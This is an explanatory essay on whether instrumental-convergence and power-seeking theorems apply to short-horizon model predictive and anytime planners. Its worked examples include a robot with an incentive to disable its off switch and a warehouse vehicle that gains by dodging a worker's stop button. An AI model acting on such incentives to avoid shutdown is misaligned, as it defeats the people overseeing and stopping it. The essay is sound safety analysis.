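# Whether instrumental convergence applies to receding-horizon and anytime planners with bounded action spaces

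## What these planners compute and what instrumental convergence claims

A receding-horizon planner is a control program that plans a short stretch of the future, carries out only the first step, and then plans again from wherever the machine is. Engineers call the method model predictive control (MPC) and use it in walking robots, drones, industrial processes, energy systems and self-driving cars. Many such programs are also anytime planners, which find a usable plan early and improve it until time runs out. Their actions, such as how hard to brake and how sharply to turn, usually come from a small or tightly limited set.

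Instrumental convergence is the claim that goal-directed systems in general tend to seek the same means, even when their goals are very different. These means include resources, continued operation and power, which help with nearly any goal. It is debatable whether the claim covers receding-horizon planners, because the classic arguments concern an agent with a distant goal that it can pursue by any route it finds, including copying itself, earning money or building new technology. A planner that steers a car scores only the next few seconds and can only speed up, slow down and turn. But the classic arguments start from an agent that searches possible futures for the actions that best serve its goal, and the planner does this several times a second for as long as it runs.

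### One planning cycle

Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, works through a small example in which a cart must stop at a target while keeping a safe distance from a wall. The cart's state is its position and velocity. Its only action is an acceleration, up to a fixed maximum in either direction. Each cycle runs as follows.

1. The controller estimates the cart's position and velocity from its sensors and forecasts where the wall will be.
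2. It predicts, with a model of the cart's motion, where a given sequence of accelerations would take the cart over the next H steps.
3. It scores such sequences. Distance from the target, speed and hard acceleration all add to the cost, and the controller rules out any sequence that brings the cart too near the wall.
4. It applies the first acceleration of the cheapest sequence.
5. It discards the remaining actions, or keeps them only as a starting guess, and begins again with fresh measurements.

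In general form, the planner solves this problem at every cycle:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}} \;\; \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \ell(x_k,u_k) \;+\; V_f(x_H)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_0=s,\qquad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\qquad u_k\in U .$$

Here $s$ is the state the planner observes now, $x_k$ is the state it predicts $k$ steps ahead, and $u_k$ is the action it plans for that step. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps. The stage cost $\ell$ is the penalty for one step; a planner that maximises reward solves the same problem with the sign reversed. The terminal cost $V_f$ scores the state at the end of the window and stands in for everything afterwards. The world model is $f$, and the action set is $U$. Designers often add further constraints, such as the clearance from the wall.

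The formula simplifies a larger problem, which *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes as finding the best response to every possible state over a future that may be infinite and partly random. MPC plans only for the current state, stops at step H and, in its most common form, replaces the random environment with a model that predicts a single outcome. With such a model, it needs only a fixed list of actions rather than a rule for every contingency. Many designers also set the terminal cost to zero, so nothing after step H affects the plan. A well-chosen terminal cost can account for later consequences.

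Stage costs come in two broad kinds. A tracking cost penalises distance from a reference, such as a lane centre or a target temperature. Economic MPC, as Reiter and colleagues call it, scores a quantity the operator cares about directly, such as time, energy, money, or production yield. The difference matters for any claim about "most goals" because engineers write only a narrow sample of the possible cost functions.

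Lee's cart also shows that replanning can't always prevent a safety violation. At 1 metre per second, with a maximum braking rate of 2 metres per second squared, the cart needs 0.25 metres to stop. If only 0.15 metres remain before the safety boundary, no allowed action can keep the cart from crossing it, however often the controller recalculates. A plan that stays clear of the wall for all H steps may also leave the cart with no safe move at step H+1, because the example has no safety condition for the end of the window.

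### How the planner finds a plan

The cart problem is easy because its cost function is quadratic and its model is linear, so a standard solver finds the exact optimum. When the model is smooth but more complicated, solvers use derivatives to search for a good plan. When the model is a black box or has jumps, designers often use sampling-based planners, which try a limited number of candidate action sequences.

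Random shooting is the simplest method. The planner draws complete action sequences at random, runs each through the world model, and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. It does this once per cycle, with no refinement. The tutorial *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (2025) states that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the input. The number of possible sequences also grows with the length of the window. With five possible actions at each of 40 steps, there are about 9 × 10²⁷ sequences, so a planner that draws a few thousand tests almost none of them.

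The cross-entropy method samples action sequences in rounds. In each round, it draws sequences from a probability distribution, typically a bell curve over the action at each step, ranks them by the planner's objective, and refits the distribution to the best few. After several rounds, the samples cluster around a good plan, or around a mediocre one if the early rounds missed the better region. Each extra round takes more computing time.

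Path-integral control, usually called MPPI (model predictive path integral control), uses every sample it draws. *PA-MPPI* (2025), on drone navigation, contrasts this with the cross-entropy method, which learns only from its best samples. In the standard version, the planner randomly perturbs its current plan, computes the cost $J_i$ of each perturbed sequence, and weights that sequence in proportion to $e^{-J_i/\lambda}$. The new plan is the weighted average of all the sequences. A small $\lambda$ puts almost all the weight on the lowest-cost samples, while a large $\lambda$ spreads it more evenly. The guarantee of reaching the optimum is weak in practice because, as Reiter and colleagues note, it requires infinitely many samples and a restricted class of models.

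Monte Carlo tree search suits problems with a short list of separate actions, such as the legal moves in a board game. It grows a tree with the present state at the root and actions as branches. On each pass, the program moves down the tree, favouring actions that have scored well so far but also ones it has rarely tried. At the edge of the tree, it adds a new state and estimates its value by simulating onward or using a learned value function. It then updates the average scores along the path it took. When time runs out, it usually plays the root action with the most visits. AlphaZero, the program that plays chess, shogi and Go, searches this way, and Reiter and colleagues cite work that recasts AlphaZero as a form of MPC.

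All four methods can serve as anytime planners, because each can return its best candidate so far whenever it is stopped. Derivative-based planners can do this because they start each search with a complete plan. They build it from the previous cycle's plan by dropping the action already carried out and appending one from a basic backup controller. With a suitable terminal cost, the controller stays stable as long as the optimiser returns a plan with no higher cost than this starting plan, even if it isn't the best one. The MIT Humanoid controller that Lee describes relies heavily on stopping early. It runs a single pass of its main optimisation at each update, because a rough plan that arrives on time is more useful than a precise one that arrives after the robot has moved.

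### How far ahead a self-driving planner looks

The nuPlan benchmark, a public test for driving software with about 1,500 hours of expert driving, illustrates current planning windows and replanning rates. According to *CoPlanner* (2025), nuPlan's simulator starts from a recorded scene and runs for 15 seconds at 10 steps a second, while a low-level controller turns the planned path into throttle, brake and steering. In the standard setting of *VLMPlanner* (2025), the planner predicts the car's path for the next 8 seconds at every step, so successive plans overlap for 7.9 seconds. In its image-based closed-loop runs, however, *VLMPlanner* plans only once, at the first frame, and executes that plan for the full 8 seconds, because the benchmark supplies images only for the start of each scene.

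Other systems plan less far ahead. The nuPlan model in *DriveAnchor* (2026) generates 3,000 candidate trajectories, and a learned scorer picks one. Each trajectory has 40 points a tenth of a second apart, so it covers about 4 seconds. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner in the *nuPlan-R* (2025) comparison, proposes paths along the lane centre, simulates each and takes the one with the best score. In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026), a learned planner suggests a path and an optimiser reworks it at every replanning instant, choosing only two numbers per step, the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path.

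Planners use such short windows partly to limit computing time and partly because forecasts of other road users quickly become less accurate. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) compares windows of 3 and 8 seconds on nuPlan data. For one predictor, the best of five forecasts was off by an average of 0.33 metres over 3 seconds and 4.71 metres over 8. With that predictor, the planning score fell from 0.64 in the shorter tests to 0.55 in the longer ones, but with a rival predictor it rose from 0.72 to 0.79. A longer window therefore improves foresight only if the model's forecasts stay accurate enough over the added time.

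### What Omohundro and Bostrom claim

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will have drives to improve themselves, guard their goals against change, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. By drives he means tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a published talk on the paper, he uses his recurring example of a chess-playing robot. Once switched off, the robot plays no more games, so almost any plan that ends with it switched off scores badly by the robot's own measure. Resources are useful too, because space, time, energy and matter help with almost all goals. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later essay on his website, Self-Aware Systems, adds that the robot could use money for chess books and tutors.

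Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal for a wide range of final goals and situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. The five he lists are self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and most people have good instrumental reason to file a tax return without having a drive to do so. Similarly, a planner needs no urge to pursue an instrumental value. It is enough that doing so lowers the value of the objective it minimizes.

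Bostrom's version has conditions directly relevant to short planning windows. His argument for self-preservation starts from a goal that "extends some way into the future". An agent that discounts later gains very heavily may see no point in developing a technology. Gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks an easy way to do it. An agent is also more likely to recognise an instrumental reason the more intelligent it is.

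Instrumental convergence can apply even to short tasks. An article in *Scientific American* applies the argument to a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. The robot has an incentive to disable its off switch because it cannot deliver the coffee once someone has shut it down. This incentive requires only that someone might press the switch before the robot finishes. But fetching coffee takes minutes, and a planner with an 8-second window and no terminal cost does not score the delivery until the last few steps.

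The opposing view goes further and denies that a search program's goals reach beyond its search space. Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project on machine responsibility, argued this in a blog post, *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018). The post argues that a chess program searches over chess moves and its goal has no meaning outside them, so more computing power could never lead it to steal hardware. That is fair for a program whose actions and model contain only the board. But the post concedes that a program whose options extend beyond the game could find the strategies Omohundro has in mind, and a robot's options do extend into the physical world. The disagreement therefore depends on what a particular planner can do, predict and score.

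### Incentive, convergence and action

"Does instrumental convergence apply to this planner?" runs together three questions, and the answers can differ.

A planner has an instrumental incentive to use a means if doing so helps it under its own cost function. For the off switch, the test compares the lowest-cost allowed plan in which the robot blocks the switch with the lowest-cost allowed plan in which it leaves the switch alone. If the first plan has the lower cost, and the cost function does not itself reward blocking the switch, the planner has an instrumental incentive to block it. Both costs come from the formula above, so a benefit that arrives after step H counts only if the terminal cost reflects it.

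Instrumental convergence proper concerns whether most cost functions would give the same result, which no single planner can settle. Testing it requires holding the machine, its model, its horizon and its actions fixed, varying the cost function, and seeing how often the incentive appears. A warehouse robot with a penalty for low battery has reason to hold on to a charging dock, but a robot whose cost function measures only its distance from the next shelf may not. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow poses the question in its purest form with Sia, a superintelligent agent about whose desires we know nothing. Any answer depends on which cost functions are counted and how they are weighted. Alexander Turner and co-authors make this dependence explicit in their theorems on POWER, a measure of how much a state lets an agent achieve on average over many reward functions.

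A planner may have an incentive and not act on it. Its search may never find the plan that scores better under the cost function, and a sampling-based planner with little time to compute misses most plans. Finding the plan once may not be enough either, because the planner executes only one action per cycle. It completes a twelve-step manoeuvre only if twelve planning runs in a row each choose the next step, while new measurements keep changing the predictions. Behaviour is also poor evidence of an instrumental incentive. A robot may stay near its charger because its designer wrote that into the cost function, or because the search failed to find the way out.

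## Which premises of the power-seeking theorems a short-horizon planner meets

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defines "most", "goal" and "power" precisely enough to study mathematically whether most cost functions would give a planner the same incentive. Its theorems cover agents that act optimally over an endless future, which a receding-horizon planner does not do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition that a planner with a finite window can meet. A short horizon therefore does not exempt a planner in principle, though it reduces the number of outcomes that can count in the argument. Engineered planners more often fall outside the theorems because their cost functions come from a narrow family than because their horizons are short.

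### A world without a goal

Turner and colleagues start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice, but leave out its reward function so that they can vary the goal while holding the world fixed. This leaves a "rewardless" process $\langle S, A, T\rangle$, with a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$ and a transition function $T$, which gives the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The discount rate γ can take any value from 0 to 1.

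To illustrate the definitions, suppose a robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, it enters a state called "off" and stays there for good. If it goes right, it enters a corridor, and its next move can take it into any of three rooms, where it also stays for good. Every state has a reward, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

Power, in this theory, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For one reward function $R$, the optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total of discounted reward that any policy can collect starting from state $s$, where a policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. POWER averages this over reward functions drawn from a distribution $D$:

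$$\mathrm{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) \;=\; \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\,\big]$$

The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't control its current state. The factor in front turns a total into an average per step, which keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

In "off", the robot has no choices and receives the same reward at every step. That reward averages 1/2, so the POWER of "off" is 1/2. From the corridor, the best policy enters the room with the highest reward. The highest of three uniform draws averages 3/4, so the POWER of the corridor is 3/4. Neither value depends on the discount rate.

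For a far-sighted agent, large differences in POWER come from moves it cannot easily undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the states' POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. At γ = 0.99 that is a hundredth of the range, so a move the agent can undo at the next step changes its POWER very little.

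### What "most reward functions" means

POWER depends on the distribution $D$. If every reward function in $D$ gives reward only in the off state, then that state has the most POWER. A sceptic could object that a claim about what agents tend to do merely repeats an assumption about what they want.

A reward function's orbit is the set of all versions of it that result from shuffling which states get which rewards. A version favours an action if only that action is optimal under it, so ties count for neither action. "Most reward functions favour right" means that in every orbit, at least as many versions favour right as favour left. Turner and colleagues define the same comparison for POWER, and for shuffled distributions over reward functions as well as single functions.

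Suppose the fork's four final states, "off" and the three rooms, have four different rewards. There are 24 ways to assign them. "Off" gets the highest reward in 6 of them and a room gets it in the other 18, so an agent that cares only about where it ends up goes right in those 18.

The definition of "most" has two weaknesses that matter for real planners. It requires only "at least as many", so an even split can count as "most". It also gives every shuffled version the same weight, although, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, designers usually try to specify a good reward function and are more likely to write some versions than others. The theorems also apply to a single known reward function only in a limited sense, because they concern how many of its shuffled versions favour an action, and the function itself may be in the minority.

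### The two results for optimal agents

Proposition 6.9, on keeping options open, holds at every discount rate. It compares the futures available after each of two actions, left and right, where a future is a discounted record of how much time the agent spends in each state. Suppose that swapping some states in pairs turns every future available after going left into one available after going right, so the right-hand futures contain a copy of the left-hand ones. Then, given some further conditions, such as the agent having no other route to the same states, most reward functions make going right optimal, and going right leads to at least as much POWER.

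This symmetry has to be exact. The fork doesn't have it, because the robot reaches "off" in one step but needs two to reach a room, and swapping states can't remove the extra step. The proposition would apply if the robot had to spend one step in a "powering down" state before "off", because one could then swap "powering down" with the corridor and "off" with one of the rooms. Turner and colleagues describe such symmetries as hard to satisfy.

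Even where the proposition applies, it may give only a tie. At γ = 0 an agent considers only the next state's reward, so if all rewards come from the same distribution, neither direction has an advantage.

For the original fork, the share of reward functions that favour right can be worked out exactly. An optimal agent goes right when (1 − γ) times the corridor's reward plus γ times the best room's reward exceeds the reward of "off". Because the reward of "off" is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability of this equals the average of the right-hand side's value:

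$$\Pr(\text{right is optimal}) \;=\; (1-\gamma)\cdot\tfrac12+\gamma\cdot\tfrac34 \;=\; \tfrac12+\tfrac{\gamma}{4}$$

The share is 1/2 at γ = 0, about 0.73 at γ = 0.9, and close to 3/4 for a very patient agent.

The other result, Theorem 6.13, needs a less exact symmetry, but it covers only agents that maximise average reward over an endless future. That average depends only on the state, or cycle of states, in which the agent ends up. If one set of these endings contains a copy of another, and neither set overlaps with the remaining endings, most reward functions favour ending up in the larger set. The theorem covers the original fork because the length of the route doesn't affect the average.

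It also leads to the paper's conclusion about shutdown. A state the agent can't leave is only one ending, and an agent that avoids it can usually still reach many others. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but discarding its score. If the player moves left, a ghost ends the game, while moving right leaves thousands of endings within reach. Moving right is therefore better under most reward functions over the game's states, although few of them resemble the real score.

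Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theorem to discount rates close enough to 1, for almost all reward functions. How close they must be depends on the environment and the reward function. The extension still assumes an infinite horizon, so it doesn't apply to a planner with an eight-second horizon.

### More POWER is not always the better route

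Optimal agents do not always head for the states with the most POWER. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (TurnTrout, 2019), a LessWrong post by Turner, gives the example of a school-leaver choosing between college and trade school. College leads to a choice of two careers, while trade school leads to a third career and leaves college available afterwards, so it gives more POWER. But if every way of rewarding the three careers is equally likely, one of the two college careers is best two thirds of the time, and the school-leaver should then go straight to college. In a formal version of the problem, Turner and colleagues calculate POWER of 3/4 for the state with more options and 2/3 for the other, yet moving towards the higher-POWER state is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

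In the comments under that post, TurnTrout distinguishes two senses of far-sightedness. The first is how little the agent discounts later rewards, and the second is the number of steps, k, that it can plan ahead from its present state. His theorems use the discount rate and assume that the agent finds the optimal policy for it. A receding-horizon planner is limited in the second sense and may not discount at all inside its window.

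He adds that gaining power is a good heuristic for an agent that can see only k steps ahead. This is sensible, but a planner with no terminal value won't follow the heuristic, because its objective gives no credit for options it could use only after those k steps.

### Dropping the requirement of optimality

Turner and Tadepalli ask what happens if the agent isn't optimal. They treat a decision procedure as a function that takes a parameter θ, such as a reward function, and gives the probability $p(X \mid \theta)$ that the outcome falls in a set $X$. The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes $A$ to a set $B$ if some shuffle φ of the parameter reverses every decision in favour of $A$:

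$$p(A\mid\theta) > p(B\mid\theta)\;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; p(A\mid\varphi\cdot\theta) < p(B\mid\varphi\cdot\theta)$$

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose a game of Pac-Man can end in one of three ways: a ghost kills him, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Each assignment that gives death the 10 yields two in which survival is best, one by swapping death's value with the cherry's and one by swapping it with the apple's. Death is therefore best in two of the six assignments, and survival in four.

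In general, suppose there are n such shuffles, they never produce the same version twice, and every version they produce is an allowed parameter. Then at least n times as many versions favour $B$ as favour $A$. The earlier vote guaranteed only that at least as many versions favour $B$ as favour $A$.

The argument does not require the agent to choose the best outcome. Turner and Tadepalli show that it also works for agents that choose the worst outcome, agents that accept any outcome above a threshold, and agents that draw k outcomes at random and keep the best. The last resembles random shooting, but random shooting draws action sequences rather than outcomes, so it will seldom test an outcome that only a few sequences reach. A procedure that does the same thing whatever the parameter is not retargetable.

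### A finite window can be enough

The paper's main example is already a finite-horizon planning problem. Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent that plays the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with five actions and whose reward depends only on the screen visible at step 1,000. They note that an exhaustive tree search of that depth could compute its choice. In the planning formula, this agent has a horizon of 1,000, no stage costs and a terminal value on the last state.

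The screens that the agent can reach by step 1,000 fall into two groups, those that require leaving the first room and those that don't. Leaving makes far more combinations of points, items and rooms possible. Let n be the number of screens in the first group divided by the number in the second, rounded down. Then at least n times as many reward functions make the agent leave as make it stay.

The proof assumes a reasonably long run, so that the leaving group is large. With a window of only a few steps, the player can't get out of the room in time, so the leaving group is empty and the player stays inside under every reward function. The theorem still covers this planner but no longer predicts any tendency to leave.

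The agent in the Montezuma example chooses a policy once and follows it to step 1,000. A receding-horizon planner with the same window would move one step and then replan to reach a screen 1,000 steps from its new position, so it might never carry out its original plan. To apply the theorem to such a planner, one has to show that swapping rewards changes the planner's actions over many cycles, and not only its plan at one moment.

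### Retargeting actions or outcomes

A procedure can be retargetable over its immediate actions without being retargetable over later outcomes, and the two kinds of retargetability can produce opposite tendencies. Turner and Tadepalli imagine that the player in *Montezuma's Revenge* will die unless its first action is "down". If reward functions score only the first action, at least four times as many favour a fatal action as favour "down", because four of the five actions are fatal. If they score later outcomes instead, most favour "down", because staying alive makes many more outcomes possible.

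Power-seeking arguments depend on retargetability over outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over actions alone as less worrying and less useful in practice. A planner with a one-step window is close to the action-only case, because each action leads to one next state and the planner scores nothing beyond it. A longer-window planner is also close to this case if penalties on actions, such as steering effort, outweigh everything else in its cost function.

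### The fork with a short window

The fork shows how the length of the window affects the count when the planner scores only the state it expects to be in at the end of the window.

With H = 1, the planner compares "off" with the corridor. Each has one uniformly drawn reward, so the planner goes right for 1/2 of reward functions. With H = 2, it compares "off" with the best of three rooms. "Off" is the best of the four for only 1/4 of reward functions, so the planner goes right for the other 3/4. A longer window doesn't change this fraction, because the robot stays in whichever final state it enters.

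A longer horizon changes the share only when it includes new outcomes. If the corridor were ten steps long, the share would stay at 1/2 up to H = 10 and rise to 3/4 at H = 11. With m rooms at the end instead of three, it would rise to m/(m + 1).

Many planners score every step, not just the last. If the planner adds up the rewards of the states it passes through, going left earns H times the reward of "off", while going right earns the corridor's reward once and the best room's reward H − 1 times. By the same reasoning as for the discounted agent, the share that favours right is

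$$\frac{1}{H}\left(\frac12+(H-1)\cdot\frac34\right)\;=\;\frac34-\frac{1}{4H}$$

This gives 1/2 at H = 1, 5/8 at H = 2 and 0.70 at H = 5. The tendency now grows gradually with H because the planner counts the step in the corridor as well as the stay in the room.

The corridor has a POWER of 3/4 and "off" has a POWER of 1/2, but a one-step planner shows no tendency towards the corridor. POWER measures what an optimal agent could achieve from a state, so we can't predict from POWER alone which way a short-horizon planner will go.

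Turner and colleagues offer a version of POWER for limited agents, which replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows for each reward function. It can be applied at the fork with later rewards barely discounted. An optimal agent ends up in the best of four final states, worth 4/5 on average. The one-step planner enters "off" whenever "off" has a higher reward than the corridor, and otherwise ends up in the best room, for an average of 17/24, or about 0.71. With H = 2 the planner also reaches 4/5. Lengthening the window thus increases what the planner can achieve from the same position, with the same world and action set.

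### Which premises engineered planners break

The table compares the premises of both papers with a typical receding-horizon planner, such as one that drives a car.

| Premise | Turner and colleagues | Turner and Tadepalli | Typical receding-horizon planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent follows an optimal policy | Required | Not required | Optimises only within a window, often roughly |
| States are finite in number and fully observable | Required | Not required by the general theorem, but the worked cases are finite | Holds at best inside the planner's own model |
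| Rewards attach to states | Required | Other parameters allowed | Costs often penalise actions too |
| Shuffling rewards gives another allowed reward function | Required | Required for the shuffles that the count uses | Usually fails |

The premise about states is easier to meet in the planner's model than on a real road, where there are infinitely many possible states and a car can't observe what other drivers intend. At each cycle, the planner takes the present state as known, and its model supplies the rest. A planner that scores 3,000 candidate paths, as DriveAnchor's does, has at most 3,000 predicted outcomes to choose from, and one can count over those. The result then describes which plans the planner would choose. How well it describes events on the road depends on the model.

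A reward on states can also cover penalties on actions if the description of the state includes the latest action. However, this changes the number of states to count, so the size of the majority can depend on the encoding.

The last premise is the serious one. Take a driving cost with three terms:

$$\ell \;=\; w_1 d^2 + w_2 (v-v_{\text{ref}})^2 + w_3 j^2$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the lane centre, $v$ is the speed, $v_{\text{ref}}$ is the target speed, and $j$ is the jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes). The three weights are positive. If two outcomes have the same speed and jerk, but one is on the lane centre and the other is two metres away from it, every choice of weights gives the first a lower cost. A shuffle that exchanges the two costs therefore produces a function that no choice of weights can express. The full vote would include many such cost functions, which this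 planner could never have.

The theorem can still apply when the reward function has only a few weights. In another version of the *Montezuma's Revenge* example, Turner and Tadepalli use a reward function with four numbers, the values of a key, a sword, a torch and an amulet. A player who stays in the first room can finish with the key or with nothing. A player who leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch, only an amulet, or nothing. If a reward function favours staying, swapping the key's value with that of any of the other three items makes it favour leaving. At least three times as many versions of the reward function therefore favour leaving as favour staying.

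Turner gives a general condition under which a tendency survives when the reward depends on a few features. Some way of shuffling the features must have the same effect as shuffling the outcomes and then reading off their features. The item values can be shuffled like this because each item is rewarded separately. Lane offset, speed error and jerk, however, all measure departures from a single preferred way of driving. Exchanging their weights changes how the car trades comfort against accuracy, but not which way of driving is best.

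The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a planner that doesn't meet it may still have the incentive. Under the three-term cost, driving steadily along the lane centre at the target speed has zero cost for any choice of weights. Standing still in the lane, as the car would if switched off, has a cost of $w_2 v_{\text{ref}}^2$ at every step, which is positive when the target speed isn't zero. Driving on therefore has a lower cost than standing still under every cost function in this family. The difference comes entirely from the speed term that the engineers wrote. If the target speed were zero, as at the end of a parking manoeuvre, the difference would disappear, and a cost function that counted only energy use would favour being off.

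### Checking one known cost function

Someone who can read a particular planner's cost function can compare two plans directly, so they don't need a theorem about most goals.

Suppose a warehouse vehicle uses the cost above, with a target speed of 2 metres per second and a window of 40 steps. Its model predicts that a worker beside the aisle will press a stop button that holds the vehicle still for the last 10 steps. If the vehicle instead drives one metre off its line for the whole window, the worker can't reach the button. Leaving out the small cost terms for changing speed and direction, being stopped adds 10 × 2² × $w_2$, or 40$w_2$, to the total cost, and staying out of reach adds 40 × 1² × $w_1$, or 40$w_1$. The vehicle therefore has an instrumental incentive to avoid the worker exactly when $w_1$ is smaller than $w_2$. If the window were only 30 steps long, the stop would fall outside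 it, so the detour would only increase the total cost.

One can still ask about convergence within this vehicle's own family of cost functions. If the two weights are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, half of the cost functions produce the incentive to keep out of reach with the 40-step window, and none do with the 30-step window. If engineers generally weight accuracy more heavily than speed, the share with the longer window is below half. A vehicle with $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$ has no incentive to take this detour, because keeping out of reach costs 80 and being stopped costs 40.

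## Whether a resource pays off before the horizon ends

The warehouse vehicle had a reason to stay out of the worker's reach with a 40-step window but not with a 30-step one, because the shorter window ended before the stop began. The same comparison works for anything that has a drawback now and a benefit later. It is simplest when the planner has no terminal value, because then nothing after step H affects its choice.

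### The payoff threshold

Suppose a resource takes $d$ steps to get, costs $c$ in total, and then lowers the cost of every later step by $s$. The planner has the resource for $H-d$ steps of its window, so getting it lowers the total cost only if

$$s(H-d) > c, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad H > d+\frac{c}{s}.$$

With $d=3$, $c=3$ and $s=1$, the horizon must be longer than 6 steps for the resource to produce a net gain. At $H=5$ the resource saves 2, which is less than $c$. At $H=6$ it saves 3, which equals $c$, and at $H=7$ it saves 4, for a net gain of 1.

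If $H$ is no longer than $d$, the planner does not acquire the resource, however large the saving, under any cost function that penalizes acquiring it and gives no benefit until the planner has it. A horizon this short therefore removes the incentive for every planner with such a cost function, which rules out convergence.

With a longer window, whether the resource lowers total cost depends on the cost function. Suppose that $c$ and $s$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that the window extends $n$ steps beyond $d$. The share of cost functions under which the resource lowers total cost is then $1-\frac{1}{2n}$, which is 1/2 for one extra step, 7/8 for four and about 0.98 for twenty. But this calculation assumes that the resource saves something under every cost function. If a robot's cost function measures only how closely it follows a path, a larger cargo bay saves nothing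 at any horizon length.

Discounting has a similar effect to a short window. Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) defines an agent's effective horizon as the number of steps after which only half of the total discount weight remains. At a discount rate of 0.95 this is about 13.5 steps, and Hutter remarks that such an agent can't plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. In the example above, a planner that has an endless horizon and incurs the whole cost at the start would get the resource only at a discount rate above about 0.82.

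Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, observed both limits in a planner that used Monte Carlo tree search. At every step, the agent could take a reward of 4 or move along a six-step chain that gave a reward of 1,000 at the end and nothing before. The search needed a horizon of at least 7 to find the large reward. With a horizon of 10 and a discount factor of 0.6 or more, the agent followed the chain and earned 33,000 over 200 steps. At 0.4 or less, it took the small reward every time and earned 792, although the large reward was still within its horizon.

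### Resources, shutdown and information

The horizon has to be compared, in real time, with how long a resource takes to become useful. A car that plans 8 seconds ahead at ten steps a second has H = 80. If moving to a faster lane takes 4 seconds, the car has 40 steps left to make up for the move, so it may well change lanes. With a 4-second horizon, it would never change lanes to save time later. A charging station five minutes away is 3,000 steps away, and no choice of weights would make an 80-step planner drive there to charge.

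A controller that plans fewer steps may look much further ahead if each step is longer. Suppose a home battery's controller plans in hourly steps. Charging the battery on a cheap night tariff from 3 a.m. to 6 a.m. costs $1.20, and the stored energy then saves $0.60 an hour during the evening peak, from 5 p.m. to 9 p.m. The savings begin 14 hours after charging starts, so $d$, the delay until the resource becomes useful, is much longer than the three hours needed to get it. Two hours of savings recover the cost, so at 3 a.m. the controller will start charging only if its window is longer than 16 hours.

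Preventing a shutdown reduces the planner's cost only from the step when the shutdown would have happened. If the planner predicts a stop at step $t$, and being stopped adds a cost of $s$ per step, preventing it is worthwhile only if $s(H-t)>c$. The countermeasure also has to work before step $t$. If an operator will press the button in a minute, the 80-step car has no reason to act. If the operator will press it in 2 seconds, the car could avoid 60 steps of cost, so it may have an incentive to move out of reach, provided its model predicts the press. Countermeasures that take minutes to prepare never benefit this planner, because it predicts the stop at most 8 seconds in advance.

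A short horizon also weakens the incentive to avoid damage. Suppose a shortcut gains 2 immediately but has a 5% chance of wrecking the machine, and each further step of operation is worth 1. The expected loss is 0.05 for each of the remaining H − 1 steps, so a planner with an H-step horizon prefers the shortcut only when H is less than 41.

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study this trade-off in agents that must stop when their budget runs out. They split the value of an action into its immediate reward and the rewards the agent can still collect if it survives. The agent can't lose more than its remaining budget, so risky actions look better to it than they are for the person it works for.

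Their example is an AI assistant whose user has 10 points of satisfaction left and ends the conversation at zero. Asking the user for more detail always gains 1 point. A moderate answer gains 10 points with 90% probability and loses 20 otherwise, and a very detailed answer gains 10 with 95% probability and loses 100 otherwise. The moderate answer has the highest average gain, at 7 points compared with 4.5 for the very detailed one. But with one round left, the assistant can lose only the 10 remaining points, so the average rises to 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the very detailed one, and the assistant gives the very detailed answer.

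An agent with a fixed deadline reaches this last step once, but a receding-horizon planner with H = 1 is at its last step in every cycle, because its window moves forward with it. Whether it takes similar risks depends on the cost function, particularly on whether a stopped machine keeps adding to the cost, as the warehouse vehicle does.

Gathering information is worthwhile only if the planner can use what it learns. Many receding-horizon planners predict a single outcome and choose a fixed list of actions, so no action in the plan can depend on a later observation. For these planners, the predicted benefit of gathering information is zero, however long the horizon is. The designer can still make them explore by rewarding exploration directly.

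A planner that allows for later observations can apply the threshold. A car that edges forward to see past a parked van may get a clear view in 2 seconds, leaving 6 seconds of an 8-second window in which to use it. Spending ten minutes mapping a new route would bring no benefit within that window.

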